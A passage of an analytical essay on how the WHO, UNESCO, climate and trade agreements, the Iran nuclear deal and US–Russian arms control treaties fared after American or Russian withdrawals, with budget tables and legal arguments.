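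The opposing argument is that an absent state loses influence, which its rivals may gain. Beigbeder thought the "empty chair" at the ILO was neither reasonable nor effective, but he wrote in 1979, before most of the changes that Carter cited. He also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had gained the influence the United States had lost.

China became UNESCO's largest payer of dues while the United States was away, and a Chinese official, Qu Xing, became deputy director-general in 2018. American officials cited competition with China over technology and education standards as a reason to rejoin in 2023. China now owes about 19% of UNESCO's dues. If the remaining members divide the smaller budget for 2027 in the same proportions as before, China's share will rise to about 24%, though the amount it pays will not increase. A larger share of the dues does not bring extra votes, and China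 would probably have gained influence at UNESCO anyway as its economy grew. But without the United States, UNESCO lacked the member best able to compete with China for senior posts and the support of other governments.

The United States was also outside UNESCO when its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, so it had no vote on the text. In September 2026 UNESCO's new director-general, Khaled el-Enany, proposed that it become a "true moderator" in the worldwide debate on the risks of AI, according to Arab News' *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate* (2026). If UNESCO takes on that role, the United States would have no vote from January 2027 on how it does so, and UNESCO would be moderating without the government of the country where many of the leading developers are based.

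## The World Health Organization without the Soviet bloc and without the United States

The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that sets health standards and coordinates the response to epidemics, has no withdrawal clause, whereas UNESCO members can leave by giving notice. The WHO's drafters left out such a clause on purpose because they thought the struggle against disease had to include every country, according to a WHO report quoted in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026). Nine communist states nevertheless tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, as did the United States in 2020 and again in 2025, and Argentina in 2025.

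### Inactive members

The Soviet Union gave notice of withdrawal on 12 February 1949. Ukraine and Byelorussia, Soviet republics with their own seats, followed two days later. *Constitution of the World Health Organisation*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty register (Verdragenbank), dates the notices of Bulgaria, Romania, Albania, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland to between November 1949 and October 1950. Recent accounts often mention seven states rather than nine, probably because only seven had given notice when the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of members, opened in May 1950.

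The three Soviet governments complained that the WHO was doing too little to control disease and spread medical knowledge. Czechoslovakia had a more specific grievance over a penicillin plant it had bought from the United States. The plant was to be delivered in two installments, and the Americans withheld the second after the Communists took power in February 1948, according to History of Medicine in Ireland's *The Establishment of the World Health Organization* (2017).

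The WHO's director-general, Brock Chisholm, refused to accept the resignations. Think Global Health's *The WHO Could Mend Its U.S. Breakup by Playing the Waiting Game* describes how Chisholm called the absent states "inactive" and said that these "erring brothers" still had their seats. In 1950, the Assembly did not accept the resignations either and asked the governments to reconsider (*World Health Organization* (1950)). Inactive members neither attended nor paid, but the WHO kept billing them every year.

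The first three states to leave the WHO had never paid any of the £87,500 they owed toward its budget of about £1 million, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Leaves U.N. Agency*. Their exit therefore removed nearly 9% of the money the WHO was counting on, but did not reduce the money it was receiving.

The WHO expanded while the Soviet bloc was away. In 1955 its members adopted the goal of eradicating malaria, and by the end of 1957, 76 countries and territories had campaigns under way or planned. *The World Health Organization*, a chapter of the United Nations' 1957 yearbook, gives that year's working budget as $10.7 million. The United States gave another $5 million for malaria alone, equal to nearly half that budget. The WHO could wait for the Soviet bloc to return partly because the United States, its richest member, had stayed.

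### The price of returning

In July 1955 the Soviet Union announced that it would take part in the WHO again. Its arrears had reached about $3.7 million, according to Press Association's *World Health Organisation*. The next year's Assembly required all inactive members to pay their dues in full for the years in which they had taken part and 5% for the years in which they had not, according to *World Health Organization* (1956). If the whole Soviet debt had come from inactive years, the Soviet Union would have had to pay about $185,000 of it.

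Fletcher writes that all the absent states had rejoined by 1956, but the UN yearbook records that Soviet, Albanian, Bulgarian and Polish delegates returned to the Assembly only in 1957, with Romania preparing to follow. None of them had to reapply for membership.

The terms were generous to the states that had left, which was rather unfair to those that had kept paying. They also set an awkward precedent, since a government that stays away for years can now hope to save 95% of its dues. But the WHO had no way to collect the full amount, and insisting on it might have kept the Soviet Union out for longer.

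The Soviet Union's return soon proved useful to the WHO. At the 1958 Assembly in Minneapolis, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease across its vast territory by 1936 (*40 Years without Smallpox*), so Zhdanov could argue from experience. His government also donated freeze-dried vaccine (*The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*).

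The Soviet return contributed to smallpox eradication but does not fully explain it. *Re-assessing the Foundations* points out that the first Assembly had made smallpox a priority in 1948, and that the WHO's office for the Americas voted to start a regional campaign in 1950. Chisholm proposed a worldwide campaign in 1953, while the Soviet Union was still absent. Zhdanov's proposal also achieved little at first. *Smallpox Eradication* describes eight years with little staff or money before the WHO began an intensified program in 1967 under an American, D. A. Henderson. The Soviet Union probably contributed most through its vaccine and by making eradication a goal that both superpowers supported. The WHO would have found it harder to secure either if it had formally accepted the Soviet withdrawal.

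### The American right to leave

The United States is the only member with an agreed right to withdraw. When Congress authorized American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations "in full for the Organization's current fiscal year." The WHO accepted this condition, and *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) reproduces the congressional text alongside the treaty.

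The first Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal on 6 July 2020, to take effect a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* explained that the United States could retract the notice at any time before then. President Biden did so on 20 January 2021, the day he took office, so the United States remained a member.

President Trump signed the order to leave on his first day back in office in 2025, and the notice dates from 22 January. This time the one-year notice period ended with three years of his term remaining. Such a period gives voters a chance to reverse a withdrawal only if an election falls within it.

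On 22 January 2026 the United States declared that it had left the WHO. It still owed $260.6 million in dues, half for 2024 and half for 2025. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told members that they did not have to accept the withdrawal until the United States paid. Lawrence Gostin, an American professor of health law, told Jerving (2026, *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?*) that Trump was violating federal law. In a joint statement, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, complained that the WHO had refused to approve the withdrawal and was claiming compensation from the United States.

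The 1948 condition is less clear than either side suggests. Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* notes that the "current fiscal year" could be the year of the notice or the year the withdrawal takes effect. On the first reading, the United States might have needed to pay only its 2025 dues, which would halve the bill. It had not paid those either, so the result would have been the same.

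Members avoided ruling directly on whether the United States had left. In May 2026 an Assembly committee agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt remained unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, the WHO's former legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that this implied the United States was still a member (*World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*, 2026). Iran faced the same penalty and paid enough to keep its vote, but the threat is much weaker against a government that no longer attends.

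Official registers also differ. The Dutch register gives 22 January 2026 as the end of American membership. According to a Just Security analysis from about that time, the UN, which keeps the original treaty, still listed the United States as a party.

For now, the dispute changes little in practice, because the WHO cannot make the United States pay, attend or share data. It could matter more to a later American government that wants to return. If the United States stayed away from 2026 through 2028 and the WHO billed it at the 2025 rate, it would owe about $650 million. Under the 1956 terms, it would pay the $260.6 million in full but only 5% of the $391 million billed for those three years, or about $280 million in total.

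### Budget and staff

In October 2026 the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026) gathered the main measures of the damage from press reports and a leaked WHO document.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base budget for 2026–27 | $5.3bn (planned) | $4.2bn | −21% |
| Staff | 9,401 (January 2025) | 7,030 (June 2026) | −25% |
| Headquarters departments | 76 | 34 | −55% |
| Senior managers | 14 | 7 | −50% |

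The budget cut is relative to the WHO's planned spending, not its previous budget. The staff figure for June 2026 is a forecast from the leaked document of November 2025, but Health Policy Watch reported a similar loss in May. The figure includes people who left voluntarily. The WHO abolished about 1,280 posts.

Closed programs are harder to count, because a merged department may keep some of its old work. Dikanska (2026), in *How will layoffs at WHO impact the fight against air pollution?*, looks at one program at risk. Air pollution causes about 6.7 million premature deaths a year, but work on it is easier to postpone than an epidemic response.

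The United States was not responsible for the whole shortfall. It had supplied about 18% of the WHO's contributions, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026). That share of the planned $5.3 billion would be about $950 million, less than the $1.1 billion cut. Other governments were also reducing their aid.

Unpaid dues, the subject of the legal dispute, make up less than a quarter of the $1.1 billion. The United States gave most of its money voluntarily, so the WHO would have no claim to the larger part of what it lost even if it won the dispute. *USA's exit from the WHO and freeze on USAID funds globally* reports that total American contributions ranged from $163 million to $816 million a year over the past decade.

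### Who has replaced the money

WHO members approved a 20% increase in dues in May 2025. If the United States had been paying about 22% of the total, as it does at the UN, the increase would raise the other members' dues to about 94% of the old total (78 × 1.2 = 93.6). That would replace most of the American dues but would not make up for any of the country's voluntary contributions.

The American exit may have made it easier to agree on higher dues. In consultations that began in 2021, about 90 of the 100 countries that responded in writing favored an increase, and the United States was among the leading holdouts (Health Policy Watch's *WHO Member States Fail to Reach Agreement on Key Element*). Tedros wants dues to eventually cover half of the budget. He says the WHO should stop being "a contractor to the biggest donors" (Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*).

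China now pays the most in dues to the WHO, but its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025, Chinese vice premier Liu Guozhong promised the WHO an additional $500 million over five years. China's mission in Geneva said this included higher dues, voluntary contributions and projects financed through a Chinese development fund. Some of the pledge is therefore money that China would have owed anyway, but the mission did not publish a breakdown.

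Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper with reason to be skeptical of Beijing, found no public record 17 months later of how much China had paid. The lack of a record does not prove that China had not paid. But the WHO's list of pledges from that day gave amounts for other donors, including $80 million from Switzerland, $13.5 million from Sweden and $6 million from Qatar, while China's entry was "to be confirmed."

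China's pledge would be too small to close the gap even if all of it were new. Spread evenly, it comes to $200 million for each two-year budget, or 18% of the $1.1 billion cut. The Swiss, Swedish and Qatari pledges total $99.5 million, another 9%. China has also nominated an official, Song Li, to succeed Tedros, so it may gain influence at the WHO without replacing much of the American money.

On 2 September 2026 Tedros told journalists in Geneva that the WHO was not in crisis, had balanced its budget and would not need a second wave of cuts. Its finances had improved since January, when Fletcher reported that it still had to find $1 billion of its reduced $4.2 billion budget. But an organization can balance its budget by cutting its plans as well as by raising money, and the WHO had just lost a quarter of its staff. Five weeks later, Arete News' *WHO leadership contenders urge major reform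 as fiscal crisis deepens* (2026) reported that four candidates for Tedros's job were calling for sweeping changes. Candidates have reason to emphasize problems that an outgoing leader would rather play down. Tedros is probably right that the WHO is in no danger of closing, but it can now do considerably less than it had planned.

### What continued and what is still uncertain

The WHO's work on standards has held up best. The Assembly of May 2026 was the first without the United States, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026). Its members still approved resolutions on stroke, the safety monitoring of medicines and precision medicine, along with a ten-year strategy for emergency and surgical care, as WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* reports. Adopting a resolution takes few resources, but helping poorer countries carry it out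 takes staff and money that the WHO has been losing.

Some scientific cooperation with the United States continued too. Scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, took part in the WHO's 2025 consultation on the composition of the seasonal flu vaccine. In January 2026 a senior American health official said such limited contact might continue. Both sides have good reason to want this, since flu strains circulate worldwide and American manufacturers need to know which ones to target.

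Other links between the United States and the WHO broke early. *The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization* reports that the US government stopped CDC employees from writing papers with WHO staff, and describes disruption to the systems for dealing with threats that cross borders. The United States has also begun to make separate arrangements, and by January 2026 had signed some 15 health agreements, mostly with African countries, worth an estimated $16 billion. That is nearly four times the WHO's two-year budget, though the agreements may run for more than two years. They could give the US government much of the information it used to get through the WHO, but other countries would not necessarily see it.

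It is too early to tell how much slower the WHO has become at detecting and containing outbreaks. In 1957 its influenza network took less than three weeks to warn governments that a new virus had appeared and that existing vaccines would probably not work. The best test would be to compare how long such warnings took before and after the American exit. The 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Tedros called the fastest-growing in history, could eventually provide some evidence. Its speed alone does not show that the loss of American laboratories or money made it worse, because conflict and the late discovery of cases can also make an epidemic grow faster.

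The pandemic agreement is also unfinished. Members adopted its main text in May 2025 without the United States, but they cannot open it for signature until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them, such as vaccines. They had not agreed by the May 2026 Assembly and scheduled more talks for July (WHO (2026)). The delay comes from disagreement among the remaining members, so the American exit did not make consensus easy. If the agreement enters into force, it will not bind the United States, where many vaccine developers are based.

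### Argentina's exit

Argentina paid only about $4.1 million a year in dues, so its departure hardly affected the WHO's budget. But it raised a bigger legal problem than the American withdrawal did, because Argentina had never reserved a right to leave.

Argentina's government relied on Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026) explains. Under that article, a state can withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Tedros replied that the WHO's drafters had not meant to allow withdrawal, and that members had refused to recognize the Soviet-bloc withdrawals. The American reservation supports him, since Congress would hardly have reserved a right it thought every member already had. Accepting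 Argentina's argument would let the other members leave on the same grounds. Israel, which backed Argentina, had told the WHO's board that it was itself under pressure to leave (Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw*).

At the Assembly in May 2026, Paraguay proposed recognizing Argentina's withdrawal, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave the question open. In a compromise, members took note of Argentina's notice, welcomed its future cooperation and declared that no further action was desirable for now. According to an AFP report carried by BSS, members had used exactly the same language in 1950.

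The wording is so vague that observers disagree about what the Assembly decided. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*, interprets it as a refusal to recognize the withdrawal, while Petrie-Flom Center's *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026) describes it as a formal acknowledgment that Argentina has left. Argentina has kept its membership in the Pan American Health Organization, which also serves as the WHO's regional office (Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Says It's Not Withdrawing from Pan American Health Organization*). Its current government can still say that Argentina has left the WHO, and a later one could probably return without reapplying, as the Soviet Union did.

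## Agreements the United States left or never joined

The WHO lost money and staff when the United States left, but most treaties have little of either to lose. Their value depends on what the parties do, so an exit mainly reduces their coverage. Agreements have decayed after American exits more often than organizations have. Since 2001 the United States has rejected or left large agreements on climate, trade and Iran's nuclear program. The other parties kept most of these going, but the Iran deal began to fail within about a year of the American exit.

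### Kyoto and the 55% rule

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. It could enter into force only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. In 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew American support.

The United States accounted for 36% of the group's 1990 emissions and Russia for 17%, according to the Sun Journal. Japan accounted for about 8.5%, and Australia, which also refused to ratify at first, for about 2%.

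| States that stay out | Largest share that can still ratify | Enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 83% | Yes |
| United States | 64% | Yes |
| United States and Australia | 62% | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53% | No |
| United States and Russia | 47% | No |

The treaty could have taken effect without Russia if the United States had taken part. The absence of the United States allowed Russia to block the treaty alone, and Australia's refusal then gave Japan the same power.

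At talks in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, both countries used their position to obtain generous credits for the carbon their forests absorb. Negotiators nearly doubled Russia's forest allowance between the two meetings, from about 17.6 million to 33 million metric tons of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would move faster toward ratifying Kyoto.

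Russia also hoped to earn money by selling spare emission rights. It only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and the economic collapse of the 1990s had already cut them by about a third. The American refusal hurt this plan, because the United States would probably have been the biggest buyer. Russia sold few rights.

Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in November 2004, raising the ratifiers' share from about 44% to 61.6% (*Kyoto Protocol*, encyclopedia article). The treaty took effect in February 2005. By then 141 states had ratified it, and 35 of them had to limit their emissions between 2008 and 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

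Every country that remained bound by the protocol's targets for those years met them, though nine had to buy credits to do so. But much of the group's total reduction came from the collapse of industry in Eastern Europe before the protocol existed. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Most of that growth was in countries without binding limits, which included the United States and fast-growing economies such as China.

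Other members' commitment to the Kyoto Protocol also weakened, though this took a decade. Canada withdrew in 2012, complaining that the protocol did not cover the two largest emitters. Its emissions were also far above its target, and it would have had to buy a lot of credits to comply. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined new targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting targets for that period took effect on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

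### Paris and the climate convention

The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement wanted to avoid a repeat of Kyoto. Each country sets its own emissions target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to reach the target. This allowed President Barack Obama to join without Senate approval, which the Senate would almost certainly have refused for binding limits.

The Paris Agreement also needed 55 parties with 55% of world emissions before it could enter into force. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement does not lapse just because its membership later falls below such a threshold. A great power that could have blocked a treaty by refusing to ratify it therefore usually cannot end it by leaving later.

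| American exit | Notice given | Takes effect | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | 19 February 2021 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | |
| Climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | |

A party cannot give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and must then wait another year to leave. These waits took up so much of President Trump's first term that the United States spent only 107 days outside the agreement. By 2025 the three years had passed, so leaving took one year. The dates of the first exit and return match those in 21st Century Chronicle, and the later dates come from two United Nations notices, *United States of America* (2025) and *United States of America* (2026).

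The third exit is from the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. The administration announced it in January 2026, in an order that also announced its departure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body (Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*). It gave formal notice seven weeks later, so the United States is still a party in December 2026, although it has stopped paying and attending. From late February 2027 it can attend only as an observer, according to ThePrint.

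Leaving the convention may be harder to reverse than the other two exits. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin both. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a president acting alone can leave such a treaty and whether the old approval would cover a return. According to Resources, lawsuits over the withdrawal or a return could leave the American position uncertain beyond the present presidential term. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reported that Democratic politicians who attended the 2026 conference unofficially nevertheless promised that the country would rejoin Paris "with humility."

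No state has followed the United States out of either treaty so far. The only other countries outside the Paris Agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, are Iran, Libya and Yemen, which never ratified it. Even Argentina, which followed the United States out of the WHO, filed a new climate target in November 2026 and sent a delegation to that month's conference. Argentina may have stayed partly because the European Union's trade agreement with it and its neighbors makes membership in the Paris Agreement an essential condition.

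### What the remaining members decided

The members of the climate treaties meet every year. In November 2025 they met in Belém, Brazil, without an American delegation, and 194 nations adopted a main text by consensus and 17 further decisions, according to UN News (2025). Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) describes the results as a voluntary plan on fossil fuels, a goal of tripling funding for adapting to climate change, and new efforts to strengthen national targets.

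A year later, in Antalya, Turkey, members again met without an American delegation and failed to agree on a main text. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact in the final hours. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the pact lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Members did adopt limited decisions on other matters, including support for countries struck by climate disasters. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the collapse on the European Union's threat to walk out. Their publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, many of which were willing to accept the text.

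The United States was absent from both conferences, so its absence alone cannot explain why one succeeded and the next failed. The dispute at Antalya was between members that had stayed. An American government that cared about the result might have brokered a compromise, as earlier ones sometimes did. The current government would more likely have opposed any mention of fossil fuels, in which case its absence made agreement slightly easier.

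### Membership, emissions and money

The Paris Agreement's high membership is a poor guide to emissions. Climate Action Tracker, a research group, estimates that the American exit will add 0.1°C to global warming (The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*). It projects 2.6°C of warming by the end of the century under current policies worldwide. The UN gave the same figure in October 2026, according to Perfil's *La ONU alertó que el mundo se encamina a un calentamiento* (2026). The agreement's aim is to keep warming well below 2°C, so the gap is at least six times the estimated effect of the American exit, and most of it is due to countries that are still members.

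Even the 0.1°C is mainly an estimate of the effect of American policy, and a government can abandon its climate policies without leaving the agreement. *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026) reports that Argentina's new target came two years late and loosened its limit on emissions. Argentina would still appear in a count of members as fully supporting the agreement.

The convention's secretariat has coped well with the loss of American money. Members approved a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, 10% more than before, and raised China's share from 15% to 20%, according to ThePrint. The American share is 22%, or about €9 million a year, and Bloomberg Philanthropies has promised to cover it. The IPCC has had more trouble, and faced a shortfall when governments met in Bangkok in March 2026 to plan its next reports (Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes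 Amid US Pull Back* (2026)).

No foundation can replace the much larger sums that rich countries give poorer ones to cut emissions and prepare for disasters. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that public pledges fell from around $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. That drop of about $28 billion is well over two thousand times the American share of the secretariat's budget.

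Much of that drop has other causes. Nearly all the old pledges expired in 2025, and Germany, France and Japan have not yet announced new ones. Gabbatiss also cites cuts to European aid, wars and the rise of the far right. The 70% drop is in pledges, and actual payments may fall by much less. Still, the United States was one of the five countries that gave most of the money, and no other donor has offered to make up its share.

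### Trade rules without Washington

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement that the United States and eleven other Pacific countries signed in 2016. Unless all twelve ratified it within two years, it could take effect only if at least six countries with a combined 85% of the group's 2013 economic output ratified it. The United States accounted for about 60%, so when President Trump withdrew the American signature in January 2017, the other eleven could reach only about 40%. Concessions to Russia had helped the Kyoto Protocol meet its threshold without the United States, but no concession to the remaining TPP countries could make up the shortfall.

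The eleven remaining members therefore wrote a new treaty, largely under Japan's leadership. It incorporated the old text but required only six ratifications, regardless of the size of the members' economies, and took effect in December 2018. The eleven suspended 22 provisions, most of which the United States had wanted. About half concerned intellectual property, including longer copyright terms and extra protection for the makers of biological drugs. The suspensions relieved members of concessions they had made only to gain access to the American market. Because the provisions were suspended rather than deleted, members can restore them if the United States ever joins.

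The new agreement was worth less without the United States, its largest market, but the eleven remaining members still gained from lower tariffs among themselves, which American exporters did not receive. American beef producers soon faced higher tariffs in Japan than their Australian and Canadian competitors, and in 2019 the United States negotiated a separate deal with Japan to close the gap. Britain joined the eleven in 2024. The United States has not returned, and did not try to under President Biden.

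The United States stayed in the WTO but blocked appointments to its appeals body, leaving it without judges. A government that lost a case could then keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing. In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. WTO rules already allowed two members to send a dispute to arbitration if both agreed, so the participants did not need American consent, as they would have for appointments to the appeals body. They promised in advance to use arbitration for their appeals and chose a pool of ten arbitrators, three of whom hear each case.

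Over 50 WTO members now take part in the arrangement, counting the European Union's 27 countries separately. By mid-2025 arbitrators had decided only two appeals under it, though some participants may have settled because they knew an appeal was possible. The main limitation is that some members, including the United States and India, are outside the arrangement, so either country can still block a ruling against it by filing an appeal that nobody hears. In his interview with Louis, Heinkelmann-Wild says that China deliberately let the European Union lead the response to the American blockade because other members were more likely to trust the EU.

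### A court and a ban on landmines

Some treaties did not need the United States to take effect. The treaty creating the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offenses, needed 60 ratifications, and the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines needed 40. Neither gave large states' ratifications extra weight. Both took effect without the United States, Russia or China. The court has about 120 members, and the landmine treaty has over 150.

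Easy entry rules did not protect the International Criminal Court or the landmine treaty from powers that had not joined them. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutors and judges, cutting them off from banks and American technology services. The landmine treaty's most serious losses came from Russia's conduct. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave because they wanted mines to defend their borders against Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

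### The Iran deal and sabotage after exit

Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and close inspection by the IAEA. In return, the other parties (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union) lifted economic sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

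All the other parties wanted to continue. But the United States also restored its secondary sanctions, which shut foreign companies that do business with Iran out of the American market and financial system. A European manufacturer that earned far more in the United States than in Iran would give up its Iranian business, whatever its own government wanted. Total, Siemens and other large companies left Iran, and the country lost most of its oil exports within about a year.

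The European Union made it illegal for European companies to obey the American sanctions, but companies feared American penalties more than European ones. Britain, France and Germany also created a trading channel that avoided the dollar. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. In May 2019 Iran began to abandon its limits step by step, since it was no longer getting the trade it had been promised. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with a limit of 3.67%.

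When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, it gave up some control over whether UN sanctions on Iran would return. The Security Council had created a procedure that let any participant in the deal restore them. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members refused to treat it as a participant. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, used the same procedure to restore the sanctions in 2025, after Iran had been in breach for six years.

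Heinkelmann-Wild classifies the American pressure on the deal's remaining parties as sabotage, and cites the UN agency for Palestinian refugees as another case. A state can also apply similar pressure without leaving. In October 2025 the United States, still a member of the International Maritime Organization, threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against supporters of a carbon price on shipping, and members postponed the vote for a year.

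### Why some agreements held

These cases differ in whether the other countries could replace what the United States took away, whether anyone was willing to lead, and whether the United States ignored the agreement afterward or attacked it.

| Agreement | Could others replace what was lost? | Who stepped in | American conduct afterward | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyoto | The missing ratification, but not control over American emissions | European Union; Russia, at a price | Mostly ignored it | Took effect, then faded |
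| Paris | Running costs, but not most of the climate finance | European Union, partly China, a foundation | Mostly ignored it | Nearly full membership, weak results |
| TPP | Yes, for trade among the eleven | Japan | Ignored it | In force and growing |
| WTO appeals | Yes, between participants | European Union | Left the substitute alone | Works for those who joined |
| Iran deal | No | Britain, France, Germany and the European Union | Attacked it | Collapsed |

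The US share of an agreement's economy or emissions does not reliably predict how well the agreement will recover without the United States. The United States accounted for 60% of the TPP members' combined economic output but only 36% of the emissions that counted toward the Kyoto Protocol's threshold for entering into force, yet the TPP recovered better. Its remaining members could keep the benefits of lower tariffs for themselves, whereas countries that cut emissions under Kyoto could not stop the United States from benefiting.

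European governments had money, a large market and strong reasons to save the Iran deal, but they could not order their own companies to risk losing American business. American control over access to dollars and American customers, which the parties needed but the agreement did not cover, decided the outcome. Before a great power leaves an agreement, it is therefore worth asking what else the members depend on it for, as well as what it contributes.

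The third condition depends partly on the other two. A great power has little reason to attack an agreement that does not get in its way, and both the Iran deal and the criminal court conflicted with important US aims. Five cases, all involving the United States, are not enough to show how much each condition matters. But they suggest that a great power is likely to attack, rather than just ignore, an agreement that limits its own conduct or protects its adversary.

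An attack can also make an exit harder to undo. *Trump's 'America First' approach has targeted international institutions*, which Debre and Dijkstra wrote just before President Biden took office, judged the damage of the previous four years largely reparable. That was true of the Paris Agreement, which Biden rejoined within 30 days of taking office. But talks to restore the Iran deal failed in 2022. By then Iran had several more years of nuclear experience, and it wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which no American president could give.

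## Arms control treaties that ended when the United States or Russia left

After the United States left the Iran deal, five governments and the European Union spent years trying to save it. But when the United States or Russia leaves a treaty limiting the weapons they hold against each other, usually nobody else can keep it going. Over the past quarter century, the two governments have left most of their major arms control treaties with each other, and the last one limiting their long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

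### The exits since 2002

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests." The clause dates from the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. Later treaties also require the departing state to explain those events, but no court or other party can overrule its decision. The clause makes treaties easier to end, but it also makes them easier to sign, because governments are more willing to limit weapons they may need for survival if they can later withdraw.

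| Treaty | Exit | Notice | Stated reason | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defenses | United States, June 2002 | 6 months | A need for defenses against terrorists and hostile smaller states | The United States deployed interceptors from 2004; Russia dropped START II, a treaty that had never taken effect |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States, August 2019 | 6 months | Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, which Washington said broke the ban | The United States tested a previously banned missile within three weeks; Russia has used the 9M729 in Ukraine |
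| Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which allowed unarmed observation flights | United States, November 2020 | 6 months | Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia | Russia left as well |
| | Russia, December 2021 | 6 months | The American exit, and fear that US allies would share their photographs with Washington | 32 members remained |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft | Russia, November 2023 | 150 days | NATO's enlargement | NATO members suspended the treaty |
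| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 | Russia revoked its ratification, November 2023 | None, as the treaty is not in force | The United States had never ratified it | Russia remains a signatory and hosts monitoring stations |

Some of these exits changed very little. Russia had stopped carrying out the CFE Treaty in 2007, 16 years before it formally withdrew. When it revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty, it only put itself in the same legal position as the United States. The American exit from the ABM Treaty, by contrast, removed a limit that both sides were still observing.

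### How New START ended

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. These are nuclear warheads ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other 18 times a year, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in a law journal. The two also exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved. By February 2023 they had completed 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

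The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the commission that handled such disputes four days before it was due to begin. The State Department declared Russia in breach of the treaty in January 2023.

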